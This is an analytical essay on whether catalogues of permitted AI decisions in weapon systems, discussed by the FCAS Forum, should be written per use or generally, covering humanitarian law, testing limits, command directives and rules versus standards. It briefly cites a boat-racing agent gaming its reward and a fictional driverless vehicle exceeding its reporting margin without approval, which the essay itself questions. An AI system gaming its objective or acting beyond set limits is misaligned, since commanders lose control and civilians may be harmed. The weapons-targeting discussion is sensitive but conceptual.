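# Should a catalogue of permitted AI decisions in weapon systems be written for each use or in general terms?

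## What a catalogue of permitted machine decisions is, and how the question arose

A catalogue of permitted machine decisions is a list, written before a weapon system is used, of what its software may decide without human approval. Each entry permits one function (such as recognising a vehicle or firing at an incoming missile) and states which objects and conditions the permission covers and what the machine does when those conditions are not met. Air-defence crews have worked with settings of this sort for decades, usually without calling them a catalogue. AI makes the list longer and harder to write, because software can now take part in nearly every step of an attack.

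On 28 October 2022 the FCAS Forum, an expert panel, asked at a meeting in Berlin how detailed a catalogue of permitted AI decisions has to be. The forum discussed the ethics and law of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a Franco-German-Spanish plan for a crewed fighter jet that would fly alongside drones and exchange data with them over a common network. Airbus, the industrial lead on the German side, runs the forum with Fraunhofer FKIE, an institute of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The website that carries the forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System* also has its agendas and minutes, which is unusual for an arms project of this size. Fraunhofer's *Future Combat Air System* says the group's guiding question is how to guarantee human responsibility "at all times and under all circumstances".

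### The question in the minutes

The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022) consists of condensed notes that don't name who said what. It leaves one question to politics and ethics: "What decision is an AI allowed to make at all?" The questions that follow are how concretely a catalogue must be defined, whether more definition also limits flexibility, and whether the catalogue is defined "per use, or generally and in principle".

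These questions came up in a session on how to transfer the rules of humanitarian law into AI. The agenda in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* schedules an hour for it and lists Tassilo Singer of the consultancy Capgemini as its leader. The 25 listed participants included officials of the defence and foreign ministries, Airbus engineers, security researchers, two theologians and a novelist. The minutes contain no answer. The closest they come is a remark that the machine can take over more or less depending on the context, followed by another question about the "guard rails" within which it should operate.

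The forum met again on 31 March 2023. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) repeat that politics and ethics should define what an AI may decide, along with the remark about guard rails. They no longer include the questions of how concrete the catalogue should be, whether it should be written per use or in principle, and how much flexibility would be lost. In a discussion with Ben Hodges, a former commander of US Army Europe, the group noted that forces would need doctrines for AI systems that preserve human control through "application-specific" use. This leans towards the specific, but it concerns doctrine and doesn't explain how to write a catalogue.

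The forum had heard arguments for both sides of the question eighteen months before it asked it at the October meeting. The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) record that Airbus engineers had assessed some of their planned uses of AI with a questionnaire from an EU expert group, which had 131 questions in seven categories. A participant objected that the questionnaire was so generic that it applied just as well to Facebook, and that nobody could derive a design from it. The proposed remedy was to study individual uses in detail with pilots and other operators. In the same discussion, someone warned against thinking statically, since at least two more major leaps in technology would come before FCAS entered service. A list that closely fits today's software could be out of date by then.

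Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and a regular participant in the forum, argues in a chapter published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation that security interests are also a reason to limit autonomy in weapons according to context. He adds that Germany still lacks a binding official strategy for autonomy in weapon systems, and that it has become pointless to wait for the United Nations talks, which have run since 2014. Without such a strategy, the forum had no German document from which it could take its answer.

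### What became of the programme

In June 2026, Germany and France gave up the joint crewed fighter that was the centrepiece of FCAS, as Rinke reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (2026). Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation had quarrelled for years over leadership and intellectual property, and according to Sprenger, in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (2026), that quarrel outweighed the political goodwill in Berlin and Paris. Germany is looking for new partners. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027, according to AviationPros' *Germany's Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026).

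Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsch-französischer Ministerrat in Brühl* (2026) reported after a Franco-German ministerial meeting on 17 July 2026 that development of the combat cloud, the network that was to connect aircraft, drones and other weapons, would continue in any case. The two governments also agreed to work on a common standard so that all their flying combat systems, from drones to fighters, can operate together, according to Boursorama's *Berlin et Paris resserrent les rangs après l'échec du Scaf* (2026). A German official quoted in Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse* calls what remains a "European system of systems".

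The surviving part probably matters more for the catalogue than the lost aircraft. In 2021, the forum's participants expected AI to sit partly in the fighter, partly in the drones and partly in the cloud. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* (2026) recounts a 2019 division of work that made Airbus responsible for the drones and the cloud. Software would have the most to decide there, without a pilot on board. A network that connects several countries' aircraft also adds a difficulty that a single jet does not have, because one air force's drone may act on a label that another country's software attached under a different list of permissions.

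### The steps of an attack, and who may take them

NATO air forces commonly divide an attack on a single target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The forum's sequence (finding, localising, classifying, identifying, attacking) is similar, but it lists the steps for recognising a target and omits the assessment after the attack.

Finding means noticing something of interest, which software does by sorting through aerial images and flagging vehicles. Fixing establishes where the object is and, in most accounts, what it is. Tracking keeps that position current. At this step, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert its operators when a person they have already chosen as a target is at a given location. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a study by Blanchard and Bruun for the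 Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the system. The step called "target" is the decision about whether the object is a lawful target, whether it is worth attacking, and which weapon to use. Here software can rank candidates or suggest a munition, and one US start-up has advertised a chatbot for the purpose. Engaging is the use of force, which some missile defences already carry out without a human command for each shot. In the assessment, software can help to estimate the damage.

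Machines can therefore be used at every step, and a catalogue has to specify how much they may do at each one. The main boundary is between autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a human has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. A decision-support system gives a human information or recommendations, for example by filtering images, predicting movements or proposing targets, and the human then decides. Blanchard and Bruun point out that autonomous weapons act only during a mission, whereas decision support is also used beforehand to draw up target lists and afterwards in the assessment.

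A single weapon system can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on its mode. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The forum cited Patriot as an example of thirty years of automation without significant issues, a claim to be tested against its combat record. Because permission depends on the mode, a catalogue entry that names only the product ("Patriot may be used") does little to establish which decisions the system may make.

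Blanchard and Bruun also describe autonomous weapons in a way that comes close to the idea of a catalogue, which puts in writing what humans decide in advance. In their account, humans first make a general decision, for example about types of target, and the weapon applies it to a particular object during the attack. They list the usual controls on such a weapon as limits on the types of target, how long it operates and where.

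Two bodies of norms stand above it. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, imposes three duties on anyone who attacks:

- Distinction: attacks may go only against fighters and military objects, never against civilians or civilian property. Civilians lose this protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker must expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage.
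- Precautions: those who plan and carry out an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

The law also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The "rule of doubt" in the October minutes, under which the machine should hand over to a human, probably refers to this requirement.

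Rules of engagement (ROE) are an armed force's directives on when, where, how and against what its members may use force. They may be stricter than the law but not looser, and they vary between operations because staffs select them for each one. In 2021 the forum made compliance with them a condition for delegating any decision in an attack to a technical system. A catalogue entry can therefore only narrow what IHL and the ROE already allow.

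### Four meanings of "specific"

The choice in the minutes between writing the catalogue per use or in principle involves at least four independent choices, though it sounds like a single one between detailed and loose.

One way entries can differ is in scope, meaning how many situations each covers. A permission may apply to every aircraft in a fleet in any war, or only to one drone over one valley on one morning.

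An entry's precision is separate from its scope, meaning how widely it applies. Lawyers call "do not descend below 3,000 metres" a rule, because it fixes in advance what is allowed, and "keep away from populated areas" a standard, because it leaves the judgement until the situation arises. Precision and scope are easy to confuse because entries for a single mission tend to have numbers in them. But "on tonight's patrol over the river crossing, the drone may attack vehicles that behave suspiciously" is very vague, even though it applies to only one night and one place. A computer can check the entry "no machine may release a weapon outside the area that the commander has marked on the map", which applies to every system and every mission.

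The catalogue's default governs any decision that no entry covers. It may require the machine to refrain, leave it free to act, or require it to refer the case to a human. The default often affects how restrained the machine is more than the entries do. A machine that may do only what three broad entries permit is more tightly restrained than one that has two hundred narrow entries but may do anything they don't mention. A general catalogue also need not be permissive, since a rule as general as "no machine may choose a person as its target" only prohibits.

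The last is who writes the entries and when. A ministry can write an entry years ahead, a manufacturer can build it into the software, and a commander's staff can draft it the evening before an operation. Blanchard and Bruun observe that both autonomous weapons and decision support can require people to decide on types of target as early as design and development. In that case engineers have written part of the catalogue, even if nobody assigned them the task, and a commander who receives the finished system can narrow the engineers' choices more easily than widen them.

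Separating these meanings makes it easier to judge the forum's worry about flexibility. Operational flexibility is the ability of a force to act effectively when conditions differ from those it planned for. Narrow scope combined with a default of "forbidden" reduces it, because every unforeseen situation stops the machine. If the default is referral to a human, the same narrow scope takes up people's time and attention instead, at least while the connection holds (the forum did ask what happens when communications fail). Precision less clearly reduces flexibility. An exact limit in the wrong place does hamper a force, but a commander who knows exactly what a machine will do may be willing to use it more often than one who has to guess. Flexibility also depends on timing, and a detailed list that the staff can rewrite overnight may be quicker to adapt than a general one that took three ministries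 two years to write.

### One permission at three levels of generality

The October minutes give the example of software that recognises combat vehicles. It runs inside a command-and-control system and supports what the minutes call a "very small part" of targeting. Pictures from the forum's demonstration software show it picking out two armoured vehicles in aerial photographs, the Soviet-designed BMP and the American Stryker.

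The 2021 meeting had considered a target that was harder to identify, the SA-22 Greyhound, a Russian air-defence vehicle. This heavy four-axle truck carries a radar and twelve missiles. It can be ready for action within five minutes and needs four to six seconds to fire after acquiring a target. Software can mistake a four-axle construction vehicle for it. Its superstructure looks different in transport than in combat, and the crew can cover the whole vehicle with a coloured tarpaulin.

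Suppose the software is permitted only to mark an object as hostile on the operator's map. The following illustrative entries, which are not the forum's wording, grant that permission at three levels.

- Broad: "The software may mark enemy military equipment as hostile."
- Intermediate: "The software may mark an armoured or air-defence vehicle as hostile if it recognises the type with at least 95 per cent confidence and only the enemy has that type in service. Otherwise it marks the object as 'vehicle, unresolved'."
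- Narrow: "On 14 May between 04:00 and 10:00, inside area C, the software may mark an SA-22 in firing position as hostile if a matching radar signal comes from the same spot. It passes everything else to the operator without a label."

The first example is a construction truck that resembles an SA-22. The broad entry allows the software to mark the truck as hostile on whatever evidence it has, since the entry contains no threshold and no instruction for doubtful cases. The intermediate entry stops the error only if the software's confidence is low enough, and recognition software can assign high confidence to a wrong label. The narrow entry prevents the false label, because a construction truck emits no radar signal.

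A BMP gives a different result. Russia and Ukraine both use this vehicle, so in that war recognising the type does not reveal the side. The broad entry still lets the software mark it as hostile if its training leads it to. The intermediate entry forbids this, provided that its writers know which country has which vehicles. That is presumably why the minutes list "Which nation has which weapon systems?" among the data such software needs. Captured and donated vehicles make this information go out of date. The narrow entry does not cover BMPs, so the operator gets an image without a label.

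If a real SA-22 is just outside area C, or inside it with its radar switched off, the broad and intermediate entries both allow the software to mark it, provided the software recognises the vehicle. The narrow entry's condition, which prevents the software from marking the construction truck, also prevents it from marking this SA-22, so the operator has to find it in the unlabelled images. The SA-22 fires four to six seconds after acquiring its target, so an aircraft within its range may not have time for that. This is the loss of flexibility that the forum had in mind, and it puts the force's own crews at risk.

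The entries also suit different authors. A ministry could issue the broad one without knowing the theatre of war. The intermediate one needs an inventory of both sides' equipment and test results for the software, so staff officers and engineers would have to write it together for a given conflict. Only the people who plan the mission can write the narrow one, and they have to rewrite it daily.

If "attack" replaces "mark as hostile", the same sentences describe an autonomous weapon. A false label on a map does harm only if a human accepts it and acts on it, though people do this too readily because they tend to trust automated systems over their own judgement. Blanchard and Bruun describe the path to harm in an autonomous weapon as direct, because the system attacks what it has wrongly identified unless something stops it. The broad entry is loose but arguably tolerable for software that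 colours symbols on a screen, but for a missile it would leave the duty of distinction entirely to a classifier that a tarpaulin can fool.

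## The case for a catalogue written for each use

People who want the machine's permissions written for each use start from this difference between a label on a map and a missile. They include engineers at Airbus, philosophers of technology, military researchers in Australia and humanitarian lawyers. Hardly any of them mention a catalogue, but they all hold that nobody can judge a machine's decision without knowing which machine makes it, about what, and where.

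### Eight uses of AI in one air system

The Airbus engineers whose questionnaire the forum discussed in 2021 did not treat AI in FCAS as one thing. Azzano, Boria and colleagues, in *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, divided it into eight use cases, which they consider representative but not complete:

- planning a mission before take-off and replanning it in flight
- detecting, recognising and identifying targets
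- situational awareness, meaning a shared digital picture of the battle
- flight guidance and control, including for swarms
- assessing threats and aiming weapons with neural networks
- cyber security
- training operators
- cutting the cost of production, maintenance and logistics

The engineers regard cyber security, training and cost-cutting as relatively uncritical so far. Other uses could become critical if people use them improperly or do not control them tightly enough. One level of permission for all eight uses would be too strict for software that schedules repairs or too loose for software that aims weapons.

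They then examined target recognition with the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), the EU expert group's questionnaire. They used two of its seven chapters, on transparency and accountability, and found about 90 per cent of the questions fully applicable. Although a list meant for civilian software needed few changes for a military sensor, this is weak evidence for a general catalogue, because the answers depend on the use. For example, whether users can trace an output back to the data behind it is a sensible question for both a target recogniser and a maintenance program, but the answers will differ. The trial was also small. The engineers were assessing their own company's planned product, and they left for later the chapters on human oversight and technical robustness, which bear most directly on what a machine should decide alone.

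Azzano and colleagues also concluded that nobody can sort the use cases strictly into black and white, because they depend on one another in design and operation. Their situational picture, for example, is meant for both human operators and automated functions such as mission planning, which read the data directly. A wrong label that a pilot would have noticed on a screen could therefore change a drone's route without anyone seeing it. This dependence weakens the simplest argument for separate catalogues, in which each use case gets a risk grade and a matching list. It hardly strengthens the case for a general catalogue, because the people writing one would know even less about where a label ends up. An entry probably has to state who or what may act on the software's output, as well as which function produces it. The engineers want operators to be able to set limits in space and time that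 fit the type of mission and the rules of engagement.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, extend the point to entire armed forces. Software that summarises intercepted Russian radio traffic may mistake a harmless local idiom for something suspicious. Face recognition raises the problem of ethnic bias, which hardly arises with the radio software. Lavender, an Israeli database that scores people as possible targets, lets humans offload the decision about who may die. A program that predicts repairs can overlook the worst failures, because an aircraft's data are often lost when it crashes. A safeguard against one of these faults does little to prevent the others. Wood and colleagues conclude that people should drop the word "AI" from such debates as far as possible and name the system they mean. Otherwise they expect confusion and, at worst, regulations that are "unworkable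 or downright foolish".

This conclusion does not quite support a catalogue for each use. Wood and colleagues sort by system and task. They leave out the circumstances of deployment for reasons of length, although they say that context and limits on use usually matter more than the system itself. Someone could accept their whole argument and still write a single entry for each system that applies in every war.

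Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a basic definition with slots that users fill in as needed: the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to (from finding a target to assessing the damage), and whether the system attacks people or objects. They intend the slots for definitions, but a catalogue could use them for permissions too. They think software that tracks a target identified by a human is much less fraught than software that finds a target and then hands the tracking to a human. A permission for "autonomy in targeting" would cover both. They also think lethality depends mainly on how a system is used, since even a household hammer can kill, so a permission for "non-lethal systems" would do little to specify what is allowed.

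### Operating limits and what a test can prove

Operating limits are the conditions for which engineers designed and tested a system, such as certain objects, terrain, weather, areas and times. Supporters of a catalogue written for each use argue that a permission should cover only these conditions, because nobody can test software for all conditions.

A narrow permission takes fewer trials to test than a broad one. If software makes no error in 300 independent trials, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 1 per cent. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials.) This holds only for conditions like those of the trials, so 300 runs in summer daylight are almost no evidence of how the software performs in fog. Suppose a permission covers four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, and the testers have no grounds to assume that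 the software performs equally well in all 12 combinations. They then need 12 times 300, or 3,600, trials for the same assurance in each, and they could never finish testing a permission without any limits.

Buyers can seldom learn from manufacturers' figures which conditions the tests and training covered. The software in the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, was trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that it is enough for a weapon that destroys vehicles and probably kills the people in them. As they acknowledge, the comparison is somewhat unfair, since engineers presumably chose varied stills. A commander would learn more from the number of images that show snow, smoke or camouflage nets.

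A confidence score does not show whether conditions have made the software unreliable. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes a sensor that is 95 per cent confident that the object ahead is an enemy truck. The score measures how well the image matches what the software has learned. In fog the software may classify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy can fool it with cardboard wheels. Devitt adds that it may be impossible for software to detect reliably when its readings have become untrustworthy. Someone therefore has to compare the forecast, the terrain and the enemy's habits with the system's operating limits before the mission, and a catalogue written for that use is a natural place to record the result.

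Even within the operating limits, the same software can be reliable in one place and useless in another. In a hypothetical example, the software marks as hostile 95 per cent of real SA-22s and 5 per cent of the construction trucks that resemble them.

| Place | SA-22s | Trucks | Correct marks | False marks | Share of marks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
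| Motorway building site | 1 | 99 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 16% |

The software and its test results are the same in both rows. If a ministry permitted any recogniser that was 95 per cent accurate in tests, its entry would cover both places. A planner who knows the local traffic would permit it at the front line and refuse it at the building site. This is probably the best argument for writing an entry for each use, because testing in advance cannot show how many trucks there are in each place.

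The manufacturer can state a system's operating limits once, and they stay the same until the system changes. Only the comparison of those limits with local conditions must be repeated for each use, so the argument does not require a new document for every flight.

### What a commander signs

Supporters also argue that commanders can be held responsible only for what they authorised with some idea of the consequences. Devitt starts from the usual conditions for moral responsibility: the person decided freely, knew the circumstances, was capable of the decision and could reasonably foresee its results. Autonomous systems make these conditions hard to meet while events are under way. Nobody can deliberate during a missile interception that lasts seconds, follow every member of a swarm, or stay alert for weeks while an underwater drone crosses an empty sea. Devitt therefore proposes deliberating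 in advance.

Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want or refuse in case they later cannot decide. The military counterpart is an "advance control directive". Before signing it, the commander rehearses with the system in simulation, where fast engagements run slowly and slow patrols run fast, so that a human can follow each decision. Lawyers, engineers and experienced operators take part. Devitt lists nine contents and leaves the details to each state:

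1. A general description of the machine, including its range, speed, sensors, communications, weak points and backups.
2. Assurances about the context, such as the terrain and weather in which the machine works, the team it needs and the conditions that make it vulnerable. This item contains the operating limits.
3. The types of mission that the directive authorises, with their parameters. This is the catalogue in the narrow sense.
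4. The legal obligations and other frameworks that apply.
5. The commander's goals, values and readiness to take risks. A commander might accept the loss of a small drone for a close look at the enemy, for instance.
6. The lines of responsibility, which separate the functions that the manufacturer designed from the behaviour that the commander authorised. Soldiers near the machine may have duties too, such as watching it and intervening.
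7. Safety procedures.
8. Instructions for handling and recovering a damaged machine.
9. Records of the machine's internal processes and surroundings, for a review after the action.

Separating the manufacturer's part from the commander's matters most for accountability. If the software mistakes a truck for an SA-22 in clear weather, which the manufacturer vouched for, investigators will look first at the manufacturer. They will look at the commander if the commander sent the weapon into fog that the directive excluded. A ministry's general catalogue could assign responsibility the same way on paper, but it could not show that this commander knew about the fog on that occasion.

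Devitt argues that a commander who signs a directive after being given only part of the facts cannot bear full responsibility, just as a medical directive loses its validity if the patient received misleading information. The directive also has to cover what the machine should not do. In her example, an autonomous vessel is near a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard, and the question is whether it should help them if doing so would reveal its position. Someone writing a general list of permitted functions would be unlikely to consider that question.

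The medical model has a poor record. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but Devitt cites extensive evidence that they often make no difference to the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few patients can foresee the choices their doctors will face. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a person, will not change its mind about the agreement, and that planners can restrict a directive to the functions whose behaviour they can plan. Her first reply does not address the main difficulty, which is that the situation changes, in war as in illness. Her second is better, and it favours narrow entries, because the fewer situations a directive covers, the more likely planners are to have foreseen them. But detail can also be dangerous. Devitt recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led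 the British into disaster.

Her directive also authorises types of mission rather than a single operation, and she expects forces to build up a library of directives, so that only the first for each weapon is laborious. Later deployments would need less writing, provided that someone still checks the old text against the new conditions.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's term but base it on mission command, in which a superior states the purpose, limits and desired end state and leaves the method to the subordinate. In their version, the subordinate can be a machine, which acts within bounds that testers have certified beforehand.

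One example is a fictional driverless vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered track. The order puts concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure exceeds the normal limits, and must report with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down by itself, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, which does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this afterwards.

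Hepworth and colleagues' example adds to Devitt by suggesting that a catalogue written for one use could be short. Their order specifies the mission, the priority and the margin, but it deliberately avoids step-by-step instructions and leaves the driving to the machine. The story is weaker as evidence that a machine may safely go beyond its limits to serve its commander's purpose, because they also made up the successful outcome. The vehicle in the story was carrying a patient. If the 5 per cent had instead applied to the edge of an attack area, the same initiative would have meant firing outside it.

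Hepworth and colleagues also argue that autonomy leaves no gap in responsibility, because humans always decide whether to deploy the machine. If they are right, someone can be held to account even under a very general permission. Under Devitt's conditions, this may not be enough. She describes "cooked apples", sane and well-meaning soldiers who take the blame although their minor role in the system left them without the knowledge or the means to act otherwise. Although a responsible commander is easy to name under a vague permission, it is hard to show that the commander could have foreseen what happened.

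### Limits that depend on the place and the hour

The most systematic account of context is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL. The study distinguishes three kinds of control.

Controls on the weapon restrict its targets and tasks, where and how long it operates, and the effects it can have. They also include a way to switch it off and safeguards in case it fails. Controls on the environment select or change the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians away with barriers and warnings while it is active. Controls through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene. Each kind of control can partly make up for weaknesses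 in the others. A weapon that nobody can recall might still be acceptable in an empty stretch of sea, while the same weapon in a town would need close supervision and might be unacceptable even then.

In its official 2021 position, the ICRC called for limits on the types of target, on the duration, geographical area and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces may use such weapons. As Devitt reports, it also called for effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. These headings are general, but staff have to set the values under them for each attack. For a drone that hunts the SA-22, they might enter "SA-22 in firing position" as the type of target, two hours as the duration, a valley without a through road as the area, and a single missile as the scale. Near the motorway site, they would have to choose other values or not use the drone.

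Duration and area also multiply each other's effect, which is one reason to set them together. Suppose that one construction truck per hour enters each square kilometre and that the software wrongly marks 5 per cent of them as hostile. In an area of ten square kilometres over six hours, the drone meets 60 trucks and wrongly marks three on average. Halving both limits reduces this to 15 trucks and 0.75 false marks. Where a truck comes by only once a week, the larger limits would do almost no harm. If a ministry had to set one pair of limits for both places, they would be too loose for the first or too strict for the second.

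International humanitarian law also supports writing the catalogue for each use, because whether an attack is proportionate can change within hours. A bridge that is empty at four in the morning may be full of commuters at eight. Some environmental controls also can't be set in software, because soldiers have to put up the barrier or confirm that the village is empty.

The ICRC also calls for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. These bans would apply everywhere, with no values to set for each use. The ICRC's position therefore supports general rules that exclude some weapons and specific entries for the rest.

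### Seven hundred and twenty combinations

An obvious objection is that the entries multiply. For example, if the catalogue treated the six steps of an attack as functions and distinguished ten classes of target, four kinds of area and three levels of civilian presence, a single system would have 6 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 720 combinations. Adding five kinds of weather would raise the number to 3,600. No staff can consider so many permissions one by one before a mission, quite apart from the work of drafting them.

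Supporters can reply that a catalogue doesn't need an entry for each combination. If the default is "forbidden", its authors write down only what they permit, and they can group combinations that deserve the same treatment. Assume that eight of the ten target classes are objects, that the other two are people, and that incoming missiles and unmanned drones are among the objects. Three entries could then deal with all 720 combinations:

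- The machine may find, fix and track any target and assess the damage, in all areas and at all levels of civilian presence (4 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 480 combinations).
- It may propose an object as a target, in all areas, unless civilian presence is at the highest level (8 × 4 × 2 = 64).
- It may engage incoming missiles and unmanned drones without asking, in all areas, with the same exception (2 × 4 × 2 = 16).

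The three entries permit 560 combinations, and the default forbids the other 160. A commander can read the entries in a minute and see where the machine may use force.

The reply deals with the number of entries but is less convincing on testing, because grouping shortens the text without reducing what the testers have to show. If they cannot assume that the software performs equally well across the 480 combinations in the first entry, 300 trials for each would come to 144,000. They can reduce this only with evidence that some combinations are alike, for example that the software tracks a lorry as well in one kind of area as in another. Combinations grouped only for convenience may hide differences like the one between the front line and the building site.

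Forbidding every combination the catalogue does not list also reduces flexibility whenever its writers forget a harmless one. Writers who want to avoid this will write broader entries, which make the catalogue less specific. In the example, the permission to find, fix, track and assess is already a general rule, since it holds for every target in every place. Only the permissions to propose and engage targets depend on the circumstances, and even they do not mention a particular valley or hour.

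## The case for general rules

Staffs that group entries to save work end up with general rules. Defenders of such rules think staffs should write them on principle, because nobody can foresee a war well enough to settle its details in advance. Lawyers were having the same argument about ordinary statutes long before it came up for drones.

### How much to settle in advance

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules. General words have a core of plain cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. In his view, better drafting cannot remove the fringe, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never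 imagined. For example, lawmakers who banned cars to keep the park quiet have not yet decided whether quiet matters more than a child's enjoyment of a toy that hums.

A catalogue has the same fringe of doubtful cases. "Armoured vehicle" covers a tank, but armies also convert armoured troop carriers into ambulances, which humanitarian law protects. Adding "except ambulances" leaves it unclear whether the exception covers an ambulance that carries ammunition. Each addition settles some cases and raises new doubts, so even a catalogue for a single mission has a fringe, though presumably a smaller one. Hart thought every legal system compromises between rules that people can apply without further guidance and questions left for officials to settle when a real case arises.

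Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, treated this compromise as a question of cost in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule costs more to write than a standard, because its authors have to investigate and decide beforehand. A standard costs more to apply, because everyone who faces a case has to work out what it requires. Fixing the content in advance therefore pays if the same kind of case comes up often enough. Applied to a catalogue and reduced to staff time, the condition is

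n × s > F

where F is the number of hours it takes to write an entry, s is the number of hours the entry saves per decision, and n is the number of decisions before the entry goes out of date.

Suppose a targeting team needs two hours to judge a case under the standard "take feasible precautions" and six minutes to check it against an entry. The entry then saves 1.9 hours per decision. If it takes 200 staff hours to write, it pays after 200 / 1.9, or about 105 decisions. With these invented figures, four kinds of decision come out as follows:

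| Decision | Number of decisions | Hours saved | Hours left after the 200 for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking vehicles on the map, 40 a day for 90 days | 3,600 | 6,840 | +6,640 |
| Firing at incoming drones, 3 a day for 90 days | 270 | 513 | +313 |
| The same, but the enemy changes its drones after 30 days | 90 | 171 | −29 |
| Attacking a target beside a dam, twice in the war | 2 | 3.8 | −196.2 |

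Kaplow's condition favours precise entries for frequent decisions and standards for rare ones. It also favours wide scope, because an entry that holds for every aircraft and mission spreads its 200 hours of work over far more decisions than one written for one valley on one morning. But if staff can write a narrow entry in four hours, it will have saved more time than it took to write by the third decision.

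The calculation so far assumes that the entry gives the right answer. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that its purpose does require. For example, the entry "no attack within 500 metres of a hospital" is meant to protect patients. It is over-inclusive if the staff have evacuated the hospital, and under-inclusive if they have moved the patients to a school two kilometres away. Over-inclusion in a prohibition reduces a force's flexibility, but in a permission it can lead to civilian deaths.

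Kaplow warned against blaming these errors on the use of rules. They come from leaving out relevant facts, and a rule can include as many facts as its drafters choose to list (for example, "a building that medical staff are using, wherever it is"). A simple standard can miss as much as a simple rule. The choice is how much complexity is worth the effort, and whether to do that work before or after the event.

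The calculation can also include errors. Let e be the harm, expressed in staff hours, that an entry's mistakes add per decision compared with case-by-case judgement. The condition becomes n × (s − e) > F. If e is 0.9 hours, the entry needs 200 decisions to break even, and if e reaches 1.9 hours, it never does. Staff hours cannot measure a civilian's death, so for attacks the formula mainly helps in deciding where to spend drafting time.

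A more serious limitation is that Kaplow's economic argument for standards is much weaker for machines that act alone. Kaplow was thinking of people who supply a standard's content later, such as drivers, firms and judges. A targeting team with two hours can do the same, but nobody can when a machine intercepts missiles in seconds. The standard then leaves the decision to whatever the software's designers and training data have put in place, rather than postponing it until someone can judge the case.

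### Mission command, and whether a machine can follow it

Mission command, the military practice of leaving the method to the subordinate, offers an argument for general instructions. The Prussian army developed the idea in the nineteenth century, and the Bundeswehr still treats it as a leading principle. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

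Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that the brigade can cross the river by dawn. In the night, enemy guns destroy the bridge, and a patrol finds a ford two kilometres upstream. An order to hold the bridge, with no reason given, would keep the captain beside the ruins. Because the order includes the aim, the captain can move to the ford without asking, even if the radio has failed. If people fight better with an aim than with a list, it seems that machines should also have a general catalogue. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues' driverless vehicle, which takes its own detour to the field hospital, is based on this idea.

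Mission command works only under certain conditions. The 2019 edition of the US Army's manual on the subject lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among its principles. Testers can establish a machine's competence within its operating limits, but shared understanding is harder to establish. The captain knows not to drive refugees into the water to clear the ford, use up the ammunition that the brigade needs after the crossing, or cross a neutral border for firmer ground. The order leaves out these and many other things because officers who have trained together can take them for granted.

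Software has no such background unless its designers supply it or it learns it in training. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained software to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The software found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The researchers wanted it to win the race but had not specified that. A drone ordered to "stop the enemy using this road" could likewise comply by firing at everything on the road, including buses. Today's language models infer far more from a broad instruction than that program could, but if a force relies on a model's inference and it is wrong, the passengers could be killed.

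Trust between people also rests partly on consequences. A captain who may face a court martial for misreading the commander's intent has good reason to be careful. Fear of punishment does not restrain a machine, and retraining it after an error is a repair rather than a punishment.

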